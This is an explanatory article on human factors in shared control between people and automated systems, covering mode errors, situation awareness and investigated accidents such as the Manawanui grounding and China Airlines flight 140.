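# Failures between people and automated systems in accidents, and the design of mixed-initiative control

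## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control, and how can that fail?

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has long examined how a person and a machine share control. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's height while the pilots plan the descent, a ship follows a programmed track while an officer keeps watch, and a car steers itself while its driver watches the road. The machine does the steady, repetitive work, and the person deals with what the machine cannot handle. To share control safely, the person must know what the machine is doing and what it is about to stop doing, and the designer must allow for what the person can do at that moment. Accidents happen when either requirement is not met, even though no part of the machine has broken and the person is healthy and competent.

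Shared control is now common on the road. In China, assistance systems that steer, accelerate and brake under the driver's supervision have reached a penetration rate of 70.5 per cent in passenger vehicles, according to ministry figures from July 2026 reported in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

### Kinds of control

A driver joins a motorway and presses a button on the steering wheel to turn on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car when the vehicle ahead comes too close. A second button turns on lane centring, which steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The driver watches the road, changes the set speed now and then, and takes the wheel when roadworks appear. This is *supervisory control*, in which the machine acts while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes.

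In *traded control*, a person and a machine control the same function in turn, as when steering passes from the car to the driver at roadworks and back again some minutes later. In *shared control*, they act on the same function at the same time. With some lane-keeping systems, for example, the driver keeps steering with both hands while a motor adds a gentle torque towards the middle of the lane, and the car follows the combined effort. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies it to cars function by function. If a driver uses this kind of lane-keeping together with cruise control, the steering is shared but the speed is traded. The speed would be shared too if the accelerator pedal gave the driver's foot similar guidance.

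De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. Under their stricter definition, a person and a machine share control only when they act together on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify, because the driver still has to decide and brake. The computer that makes rapid corrections to keep an unstable military aircraft in the air does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that work unaided.

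In the motorway example, the driver has so far started every change in who controls what. When only the person may start such a change, the arrangement is called *human-initiative control*. In *mixed-initiative control*, the machine may start one too. For example, the car might sound a *takeover request*, the signal that the driver must resume control, or it might brake by itself just before a collision. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) uses the same terms for robots meant for disaster sites. With human initiative, only the operator can switch between driving the robot by joypad and letting it navigate to a point on a map. With mixed initiative, software that measures how well the robot is progressing can also make the switch. If a machine can only suggest a change, the arrangement is still human-initiative control.

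Changes of control also differ in how much choice the person has. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, sort them into six types by who starts the change, who is in control afterwards and, if the driver starts it, whether the situation required it. A driver who turns on cruise control on an empty road can wait for a better moment, but one who answers a takeover request, or who grabs the wheel unprompted after noticing that the lane markings have vanished, cannot.

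### Four functions inside one task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to decide which parts of a task to automate and how far. They separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In adaptive cruise control, a sensor measures the gap to the car ahead, a computer works out how fast the gap is closing and selects a rate of braking, and the brakes apply it. A collision warning automates the gathering and analysis but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver.

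Parasuraman and colleagues also insist that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it. Cruise control spares the driver from working the pedals but adds the new job of checking whether the system is keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. To do that, the driver must still gather and analyse information about the road, but no longer makes the constant small corrections that used to force them to look.

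An older approach permanently assigned each function to whichever party did it better. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces the best-known list, drawn up by Paul Fitts and colleagues in 1951. It assigns judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning to people, and speed, precise force and routine repetition to machines. Critics object that such a list ignores circumstances and treats the assignment as fixed, whereas in a car it may change several times in one journey. Partial automation also fits the list poorly. Lu and colleagues note that machines excel at repetitive work such as monitoring, yet a car with lane centring and cruise control leaves the driver with little to do except monitor.

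### Driving levels and driving states

Carmakers and regulators usually describe this division of work by the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). At Level 2, or *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly and intervenes when needed. At Levels 3 and 4, the car drives itself under defined conditions. A person must take over at Level 3 after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction, but a Level 4 car can keep the risk down without a person taking over.

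SAE International, an engineering standards body, cautions that these one-line descriptions are not the formal definitions, but their wording still shapes what drivers expect. In an earlier chart, SAE International (2021) told the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car to drive "when the feature requests". The newer description adds an evident malfunction as a reason to take over, so a Level 3 driver cannot always count on an alert.

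A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use, so the same car may move between levels during a trip. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, regardless of what the driver does. In an example from SAE International, a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

An investigator needs to know what the driver was actually doing, so Lu and colleagues describe driving by who steers, who controls the speed and how closely the driver monitors, which they express as a number, alpha, between 0 and 1. Suppose three people use the same Level 2 system. One watches the road all the time (alpha is 1), another looks up occasionally (alpha is somewhere between) and the third has fallen asleep (alpha is 0). Although all three are driving at Level 2, Lu and colleagues place them in three different driving states, and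 only the first driver is doing what Level 2 requires.

### Situation awareness and the loop

A driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. The researcher Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as perceiving the relevant things, comprehending what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a parked sports car whose front wheel is turned towards the road. A driver with good situation awareness notices the wheel, realises that the car may pull out, and gets ready to brake. Another driver may look straight at the wheel and draw no conclusion.

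A supervisor also has to keep track of the machine, especially its *mode*, the state that determines how it behaves and what each command does. On the motorway, this means knowing whether lane centring is still on, what speed is set, and whether the system responds to traffic lights or only to other vehicles.

A supervisor who has lost track of the situation, or lost the skill to act in it, is *out of the loop*. The loop is the cycle in which a person sees what is happening, acts, and sees the result. According to Merat and Louw, prolonged supervision can make people inattentive, drowsy, and less aware of their surroundings and the system, and over a longer time their skill may decline. Lu and colleagues add that the workload becomes uneven, with too little to do while the automation runs well and too much when a problem suddenly arises.

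The evidence for these effects is uneven. De Winter and colleagues point to studies in which automated driving *improved* situation awareness. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they have attention to spare. The researchers find few experiments on loss of skill through automation. A proper test would be hard to arrange because it would have to keep one group away from the automation for a long period while another group kept using it.

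In a 1958 laboratory experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, participants learned to hold a model aircraft level and on target. When they returned one to two years later, they performed worse in the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice. Other studies found that people generally retain such continuous skills well and forget step-by-step procedures more readily. If that applies to vehicles, an unpractised operator may still steer adequately but fumble the steps for taking back control.

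### Authority, ability and responsibility

The party controlling a car at a given moment may not be the one who should be, or the one who will answer for the result. Merat and Louw discuss cars using terms from Flemisch and colleagues, who in 2012 set out how authority, ability and responsibility relate to control. *Authority* is the power to determine what the vehicle does at a given moment, and it depends on what the design allows each party to do. A driver who successfully steers against the lane centring has used that authority through an *override*, an input by one party that defeats the other's command. *Ability* is having the skill and the means, including time, to act well. *Responsibility* is being accountable for what happens.

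A person's authority, ability and responsibility should match. A designer should not give anyone more authority than they are able to use, and nobody should be responsible for something they have neither the authority nor the ability to control.

An hour into a motorway drive, a driver's responsibility and authority may no longer match their ability to control the car. The driver is responsible for the car throughout and has the authority to override it at any time by steering or braking. If the lane centring drops out in a bend while the driver is looking at the navigation screen, the driver may have a second or two to look up, grasp what has happened and steer. The driver's responsibility and authority haven't changed, but the driver cannot correct the car's path before realising that it has stopped steering.

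Merat and Louw report a simulator study by their own group that comes close to this case. The automation failed "silently", without any takeover request. In one drive, participants only had to monitor the road, and the experimenters had them read words on roadside message signs to keep them looking at it. In the other drive, they read the signs and also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With this extra task, participants took longer to take over, left their lane significantly more often, and moved their eyes more erratically between the road and the dashboard. The task both increased their workload and gave them a reason to look away from the road, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. The study does show that a system can return the whole driving task to someone who is not ready to take over.

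Merat and Louw suggest that the person should have less authority to take control the longer the system has been driving. That would bring the driver's authority closer to their ability. But unless responsibility moved as well, the driver would be responsible for a car they were no longer free to direct.

### Five kinds of breakdown

If the driver believes that the car is steering and the car has handed the steering back, nobody steers. Lu and colleagues leave this condition out of their list of driving states because neither party is performing the task, and they note that the automation may then attempt a pre-programmed action to reach a safer condition. What an automated vehicle does by itself to get there when nobody takes over is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. A steering gap of this sort is one result of failed communication between person and machine, which takes five main forms:

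- The person misreads the machine's state, and may then commit a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but that the person takes while the machine is in another.
- The person and the machine command against each other, as when a driver steers around an obstacle and the lane-keeping motor pushes the wheel back.
- The supervisor is not watching when needed, often through *overreliance*, which is dependence on automation beyond what it can do.
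- Control returns too abruptly, so that the person has to act before working out what is going on.
- A question between machine and person gets a wrong or late answer, for instance when a driverless car stops at a blocked junction and a distant employee misjudges whether it may proceed.

The last case belongs to *remote assistance*, in which a person at a distance responds to an automated vehicle's requests or gives it guidance without steering it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, announced a voluntary best practice for training and assessing remote assistants only in August 2026. AVSC (2026) presents it as a common baseline for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5.

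An accident usually has several causes, and more than one of these breakdowns may be among them. In October 2025, a car with its driving assistance switched on hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, killing three people. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official report named the driver's overreliance and distraction as the primary causes. City News Service also reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and that the car failed to detect the trailer. An attentive driver or a car that detected the trailer might have avoided the collision, and it would not have happened if the trailer had not been standing in the lane. In an accident like this, one can properly claim only that a single breakdown, such as overreliance, contributed to the crash.

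## Why do operators misread what the machine is doing, and what helps them see it?

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one, such as typing a password with caps lock on. An *automation surprise* happens when the machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do what the operator expected. Mode errors often lead to automation surprises because the operator notices the mistake only when the machine responds oddly. A surprise can also happen without operator error, such as when an autopilot changes mode by itself.

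*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, describes mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. It occurs only when the user loses track of the mode and the machine treats the same input differently in different modes. If a lever had the same effect in every mode, an operator who forgot the mode could still use it safely.

### How automation makes its modes hard to follow

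Researchers first studied mode errors in word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until the user acts and usually show the result at once. Sarter and Woods (1993) explained in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that automated cockpits are harder to follow. Their main example is the flight management system, which pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing. It has at least five modes for changing altitude. Pilots can choose the mode that suits the situation, but they must know how each one flies the aircraft, how to switch between them, and which one is active. Much of this work falls in the busiest parts of the flight, such as the final approach, when the modes may change several times in quick succession.

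Modes can also change without a new command from the crew. This may happen when the aircraft reaches a height that the crew programmed earlier, or when the system intervenes to keep it out of an unsafe condition. In other cases, one pilot may change a setting without the other noticing, or a pilot may select a mode by accident because the effect of a knob can depend on the state of the system.

An unintended selection of this kind contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had set, so the system was already in a mode for levelling off there. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the system went into "open descent". In that mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft holds its speed by adjusting its pitch, and altitude limits in the programmed flight path do not apply. Without engine power, the aircraft could keep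 up its speed only by descending much too fast. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the set altitude, and so had no reason to expect a change of mode or to look for one. The crew realized what had happened only ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The aircraft would also have entered the same mode if the pilot had pulled the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, or pulled the speed knob during a fast descent mode called "expedite". A pilot who knew only the direct method would have had no reason to connect either action with that mode.

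Cockpits also gave pilots weak feedback. In one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees look almost the same there, so the pilot has to check a separate indication to tell them apart. Designers had reduced or removed older cues, such as moving throttle levers and changes in noise. A wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, and an operator can then make a mode error by failing to step in, whereas the user of a word processor has to press a key to make one.

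*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what it will do. An operator who reads the mode display correctly can still have trouble with the other two.

Sarter and Woods tested all three with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of part of the cockpit. They designed the flight to reveal what the pilots knew about the automation. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65 per cent did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 handled the automation without error, and one of those said he was following the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing. Later, the pilots had to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew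 only one of several ways to do this, and 14 believed in at least one inappropriate method.

The scenario exposed gaps in licensed airline pilots' understanding that routine flying had not, but it was deliberately difficult, so these proportions do not show how often pilots lose track of the mode on ordinary flights. Some pilots could describe the takeoff modes correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others typed in a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not follow it. A human colleague would have understood from the entry that the pilot wanted to reach the new target.

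### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, was surveying uncharted water off the southern coast of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024 when it ran onto a reef. All 75 people on board abandoned the ship, and it sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes mainly from the bridge's voyage data recorder.

The ship had two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to steer the ship as well as drive it. Under manual control, which the crew called "in hand", an officer could turn the ship with the thruster controls. In autopilot, the system steered to hold a heading, and these controls could not turn the ship.

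The Court worked out the mode from how the thrusters moved. Both responded in hand, whereas in autopilot the port thruster stayed in line with the ship and the starboard thruster made the corrections. On this evidence, the ship was in hand at 18:04:10, in autopilot at 18:06:20, in hand again at 18:11:25 and back in autopilot at about 18:13:08. An officer on the bridge therefore had to keep track of three mode changes in nine minutes while also directing the survey.

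| Time | Event | Time from the first failed turn |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 (approx.) | The ship is in autopilot, heading 340° towards the reef | 1 min 39 s before |
| 18:14:47 | The officer demands a turn to starboard; the thrusters do not follow | 0 |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" | 1 min 10 s |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power | 1 min 56 s |
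| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100 per cent; both thrusters still drive ahead | 2 min 13 s |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first touches the reef, at about 10.7 knots | 3 min 12 s |
| 18:27:34 | Someone suggests taking the ship "out of auto" | 12 min 47 s |
| 18:27:40 | The autopilot is off and the crew has full control again | 12 min 53 s |

The ship hit the reef just over three minutes after the first failed turn. Another 9 minutes 35 seconds passed before anyone suggested leaving autopilot, and the change took about six seconds.

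The officer's attempt to stop the ship probably drove it harder towards the reef, because the thrusters seem to have followed his commands for power but not for direction. To stop the ship, they had to swivel round and push the other way. The recorder shows a clear difference between the angle he ordered and the actual angle, and the ship sped up from about 6 knots as he raised the power from 40 to 100 per cent.

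A thruster failure would have explained everything the officer saw. The ship would not turn or stop, and larger commands did not change its course. Two earlier events would also have made a breakdown easier to believe, though they don't prove he was expecting one. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and about a minute before the failed turn he and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns.

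He asked for a sharper angle, then more power, then full astern. None of these could have corrected the belief that the thruster was broken, because a healthy thruster in autopilot didn't respond to his steering either. After the grounding, the crew selected the backup control for both thrusters and again got no response, which looked like another sign of a fault. The best evidence against a fault was that the ship held a heading of 340° in a wind of 20 to 25 knots, which suggests that something was still steering it.

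The Court found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering failure. It also found that the crew did not follow the bridge card for a thruster control failure, whose first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. The officer could have regained control by following the card, even with the wrong cause in mind. It is good to design emergency procedures that work despite a wrong diagnosis, because a crew that has misread the mode will usually look up the wrong problem.

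The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) had already reported that the crew did not realise the ship was still in autopilot. The final report gives three direct causes: the ship was heading towards land, the crew lost awareness that the autopilot was on, and they mistakenly believed there was a thruster failure and did not follow the card.

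Nobody on the bridge was well placed to catch the mistake. The navy required its officers to hold a "platform endorsement", which certified that they understood their particular ship's systems and handling. The officer in charge at the time held one, but the Court decided he was not eligible because he had not completed the required courses. His supervisor had no endorsement, had not finished the thruster training, and did not understand the ship's operation well enough to supervise him. The commanding officer, who reached the bridge 39 seconds before the grounding, had no endorsement either.

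Other failings had brought the ship close to the reef with little margin. The person planning the survey was doing so for the first time and wasn't qualified for the role. The electronic chart system contained no navigation plan for the survey. The Court found no evidence that the navy had ever formally cleared the ship for survey work, and the ship had sailed with 20 reported personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45. The officer also said a question from his supervisor had distracted him. The Court ruled out fatigue as a factor in the grounding.

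In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said that the fleet's ships have little in common, so people must learn new procedures each time they move. That makes mode errors more likely, since a habit that is safe on one bridge may be wrong on another. The Court's recommendations deal with training, risk management, procedures, staffing and similar matters, but none of the headings concerns the design of the bridge controls. Even with better training, the next crew would still have a lever that has no effect on steering in one of its modes.

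### Three accidents with different mechanisms

On *Manawanui*, the crew forgot a mode that someone on board had selected. In three other accidents, all investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew lost track of what the machine was doing in a different way.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. According to the NTSB's 2014 report, the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected would bring the aircraft down. The altitude set in the system was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, which leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The crew did not notice in time that the aircraft was slowing, and it struck the seawall in front of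 the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The Asiana pilot relied on the autothrottle to keep up the speed after his own action had stopped it from doing so. Most of Sarter and Woods's pilots had made the opposite mistake in the aborted takeoff, not realising that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. The NTSB listed the Asiana crew's handling and monitoring of the approach first among the causes. It also said that the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, made a mode error more likely.

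The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the confusion began when the commanding officer ordered a second sailor to take over the thrust so that the sailor at the wheel could concentrate on steering. The crew unintentionally moved the steering to the second station as well. The first sailor's wheel stopped working, and he reported a loss of steering. The controls for the two propeller shafts were also no longer linked, so an order to slow down at first slowed only one shaft, which added to an unwanted turn to the left.

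As on *Manawanui*, the crew thought that working equipment had failed. The sailor at the wheel was responsible for steering, but another station had the authority to steer. The steering was in a backup manual mode, which let one station take control without the other's agreement. Having to confirm the transfer would have alerted the sailor at the wheel that he was about to lose the steering.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket on 10 June 1995, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. According to the NTSB's 1997 report, the cable to the ship's GPS aerial had separated soon after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and so does not correct for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver sounded a brief alarm, then showed the change in small letters on its screen. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated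 positions. Successive watch officers failed to notice for about 34 hours, by which time the ship was some 17 miles off course.

The automation on the *Royal Majesty* responded normally to every command, so nothing prompted the officers to doubt it. They would have seen the discrepancy if they had compared its position readings with those from an independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge. The NTSB blamed both the officers' overreliance on the automation and flaws in the bridge system's design.

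### Mode confusion in cars

Drivers confuse modes too, even when they are paying attention. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, 2025) reviews three studies of Tesla's Model S on real roads. For a study published in 2017, Mica Endsley kept a record of driving a Model S for six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she had meant to change lanes.

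Banks and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers were often wrong about which mode the car was in, although they were alert and wanted to stay in control. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants thought the car was steering itself when only the cruise control or no automation was on. They often learned of their mistake from the researchers or the car's behaviour rather than from its display. One man noticed that he had to steer, and only then saw that the large blue symbol for automatic steering was missing from the dashboard.

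These three studies cannot show how often mode confusion causes crashes, because none of the mode confusions in them led to a hazardous event and one of the studies records the experience of a single driver. The third study does show a weakness of displays that mark a mode with a symbol. When the mode ends, the driver has to notice that the symbol has disappeared.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues wanted to give the authorities that approve new cars a way to find such problems. They chose a BMW 740d because it offers an unusually wide range of driving modes. It has ordinary cruise control, a Level 2 mode that requires hands on the wheel, another Level 2 mode that allows hands off the wheel but requires eyes on the road, and a Level 3 mode for motorway queues at up to 60 km/h.

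The researchers first used the owner's manual to draw a diagram of the car's modes and the transitions between them. For each message between driver and car, they then asked whether it would be sent, received and correctly understood. They also counted delayed feedback as a source of confusion. Finally, they drove the car on roads around Düsseldorf to check the transitions that looked doubtful.

The researchers judged confusion most likely when the car moved from hands-on to hands-off driving within Level 2 and when it went from Level 3 back to fully manual driving. The car's manual did not make clear how to switch to hands-off driving, or which mode would follow when the Level 3 system switched off. It also described green lights in the steering wheel rim for both Level 2 modes. The researchers enabled these lights, but during their drives the rim lit up only when the car prompted the driver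 to take over. A driver who had read the manual might have thought an unlit rim meant the assistance was off.

This method shows where a driver could go wrong but does not measure how many drivers do. Mode confusion is hard to measure because a slow reaction may come from tiredness or distraction, and a questionnaire records only what drivers say they know. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe an approach by Kurpiers and colleagues that tests drivers' knowledge of the system and records where they look and how they drive. This could distinguish a driver who never understood the modes from one who understood them but lost track of which was active.

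### What helps

The usual remedy is a *mode annunciator*, a lamp or short text that shows which mode is active. In airliners, these are lamps on the flight control panel and green or white text on the pilots' main displays (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Pilots often do not look at them. In a study published in 2001, Randall Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the system changed mode by itself. Some looked at the annunciation but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft.

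Modes rarely change during most of a flight, so, as Sarter and Woods point out, a pilot does not need to watch the annunciator continuously and can look when a change is due. This habit is reasonable, but it fails when a change is unexpected, and those changes are the most likely to cause trouble. Larger text would help a pilot who looks at the annunciator, but would do less for one who sees no reason to look.

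Designers could instead offer fewer modes, which would leave operators less to track. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, put the responsibility on designers who add modes without supporting the extra work of tracking them. But customers ask for different functions, and pilots need more than one way to descend because the most economical way is not always the most precise. Less experienced pilots in the simulator research limited themselves to one familiar method almost everywhere, even when another would have worked better. Designers can at least remove modes that few people need and avoid giving one control different effects in different modes. Engineers can also use a computer to search a model of the system for combinations that would mislead an operator.

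Sound and touch can reach an operator who is looking elsewhere. In 1992, Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton tested visual and physical signals in a text editor with two modes. Participants switched modes with a key or a foot pedal, and some also had a visual signal of the current mode. The visual signal reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. In a second experiment, a pedal that participants had to keep pressed worked better than one that stayed down by itself, because the effort of holding it reminded them which mode they were in. Designers cannot apply this idea directly to an autopilot, since its purpose is to let the operator stop making a continuous effort. It suits brief modes better, such as a manual correction during which the operator holds down a button.

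Vibration can alert operators to a change without requiring continuous effort. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter reported in 1999 that pilots in a simulator detected more unexpected mode changes, and detected them faster, when they felt a vibration on the wrist than when they had only the visual display. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. But a simple vibration indicates only that something has changed, and the pilot must still find out what. It is also brief, so operators need another indication that remains for as long as the new mode does. The *Royal Majesty*'s brief alarm could not help the officers who came on watch hours later.

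Physical controls provide another kind of touch cue. On the *John S. McCain*, the sailor controlling the thrust used a touchscreen. The NTSB found that the touchscreen kept him from feeling that two levers were out of line, a cue that might have helped him notice that the shafts were no longer working together.

A display can also show what the machine will do next and what its limits are. A warning that a lower altitude setting would put the engines to idle would have been more useful to the Bangalore crew than the name of the new mode. Sarter and Woods suggest displays that trace the automation's past and future actions, but note that future actions are difficult to show because they depend on events that have not happened yet. Limits are simpler to show, and drivers cannot be expected to remember them all. The BMW manual lists more than 30 conditions for the Level 3 system, including a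 dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washing fluid to clean the sensors, and a driver without gloves. A driver needs to know whether the system is available now and which condition is about to fail.

A machine can also show why it is not responding. Sarter and Woods discuss "forcing functions", which block an inappropriate action until the operator has corrected the problem. In the crudest version, the machine does nothing. The effect was similar on *Manawanui*, where the ship did not respond to the officer's steering commands and he concluded that the thrusters had failed. A message beside the lever, "autopilot on, lever cannot steer", would have contradicted his diagnosis at the first failed turn, more than three minutes before the ship reached the reef. Another solution is to let a firm movement of the lever disengage the autopilot, but then the designer has to decide when a person's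 command should override the machine's.

Training also matters, but it has to include more than facts about the system. The simulator pilots who could explain the modes afterwards but had not acted correctly needed practice using what they knew. Sarter and Woods add that good automation makes this practice harder to get, because it handles routine situations so well that each operator seldom meets the difficult ones. Training therefore has to keep the necessary knowledge fresh for years.

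Each of these remedies gives the operator more to see, hear or remember, which can add to the workload. Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on "transparency", which means letting people see what an automated system is doing and why. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance. It did so without adding to mental workload when people were responding to the system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task and how well the designers built the extra information into the main display.

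That variation makes sense, because information can either reduce the operator's work or add to it. A message that the lever cannot steer in autopilot spares the operator from having to make a difficult inference. A second panel of mode names gives the pilot more data to interpret, probably during the approach, when time is shortest. Questions from the machine can also add work. Sarter and Woods warn that a system unable to infer what its operator wants would have to query almost every action.

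An alarm doesn't help if the operator still has to work out what is wrong. *Manawanui*'s electronic chart system began sounding an alarm at 18:15:20, just over two and a half minutes before the ship reached the reef. The recorder picked up no comment on it from anyone on the bridge. By then the officer knew that the ship was not turning, but he needed to know that the autopilot was on.

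## What happens when person and machine command against each other?

*Manawanui*'s autopilot prevented the officer's steering commands from taking effect. Other machines carry out the person's commands through one part of the vehicle while working against them through another. The two efforts can cancel out, so that the vehicle keeps moving almost as the person intended and its path doesn't reveal the conflict. When one side lets go or reaches the limit of its travel, the other side's command takes full effect at once.

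A pilot and an autopilot can command against each other in an airliner because two surfaces at the tail raise or lower the nose. The *stabiliser* is the small horizontal wing, and the *elevator* is a hinged flap along its back edge. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column, and they must keep applying force to hold it there. To remove that force, they or the autopilot tilt the whole stabiliser, which is called *trimming*. The two surfaces normally stay nearly in line, but a pilot can hold the elevator nose-down while the autopilot trims the stabiliser nose-up. If both reach their limits, the stabiliser has the stronger effect. On the Airbus A300, it had about three times the elevator's area, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

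### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was hand-flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the events from the flight recorders. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, a switch on the thrust levers that pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path.

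Thirteen seconds later, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which pilot did it or why. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began to climb. The captain had told the first officer to get back down to the descent path, and the first officer kept pushing the column forward.

Over about 18 seconds, the autopilots trimmed the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer pushed harder on the column, and the aircraft descended towards the runway. The column felt heavy, but the aircraft was roughly following the flight path he wanted. He tried to relieve the load with the trim switch on the column, which had no effect while the autopilots were on.

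The autopilots went off after about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. The aircraft was now slow, with its nose high, which triggered "alpha floor", a protection that adds thrust when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and is close to a *stall*, a sudden loss of lift. The A300's engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. The captain took over at about 510 feet and met strong resistance even with the column fully forward. He decided to go around, which added still more thrust. The aircraft pitched up to more than 50 degrees, stalled at about 1,730 feet and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

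The captain saw at once that the first officer had triggered the lever, told him to disengage it, and reminded him twice that the aircraft was in go-around mode. But neither pilot understood well enough how to leave that mode or what the autopilots would do to the stabiliser while it was active. Selecting land mode would not cancel a go-around. If a pilot selected only a new vertical mode, the words "go around" disappeared from the display although part of the function remained active.

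Airbus had allowed pilots to overpower the autopilot's elevator commands so that they could deal with a faulty autopilot. In most modes, a force of more than 15 kilograms on the column also disconnected the autopilot. In land and go-around modes, no amount of force disconnected it, and it kept control of the stabiliser. According to the FAA, the design relied on the assumption that crews would not keep pushing for long with the autopilot engaged.

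The operating manual described the override as a protection against a malfunctioning autopilot, but it also told pilots not to work against an autopilot that was working normally. It did not say how to tell the two apart. A pilot who has misunderstood the mode can mistake a normal autopilot for a faulty one.

The crew might still have noticed the stabiliser moving, but its position indicators and trim wheels were on the centre pedestal of a dark cockpit, and the wheels turned almost silently. A warning called the "whooler" sounded when pilots trimmed by hand, and Airbus had originally designed it to sound in automatic flight too. The British authorities found that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it. Airbus instead disabled it whenever an autopilot was in command. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought a continuous sound would have led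 the crew to suspect something was wrong.

Four months after the accident, the NTSB (1994) concluded that it would probably have been prevented if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed, or if an alert had signalled that the stabiliser was moving. The Japanese investigators listed twelve factors, including the design of the go-around lever, which a pilot can catch during normal use of the thrust levers, as well as poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over.

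### The warnings before Nagoya

Crews had pushed against this kind of autopilot before. In 1985, the pilots of an A300-600 pushed the nose down, apparently believing that the autopilot was off, while it trimmed the nose up. The nose eventually reached 24 degrees up. In 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around lever, then held the column forward to spare his passengers a sudden climb. The nose later rose to more than 35 degrees, and the speed fell to 94 knots.

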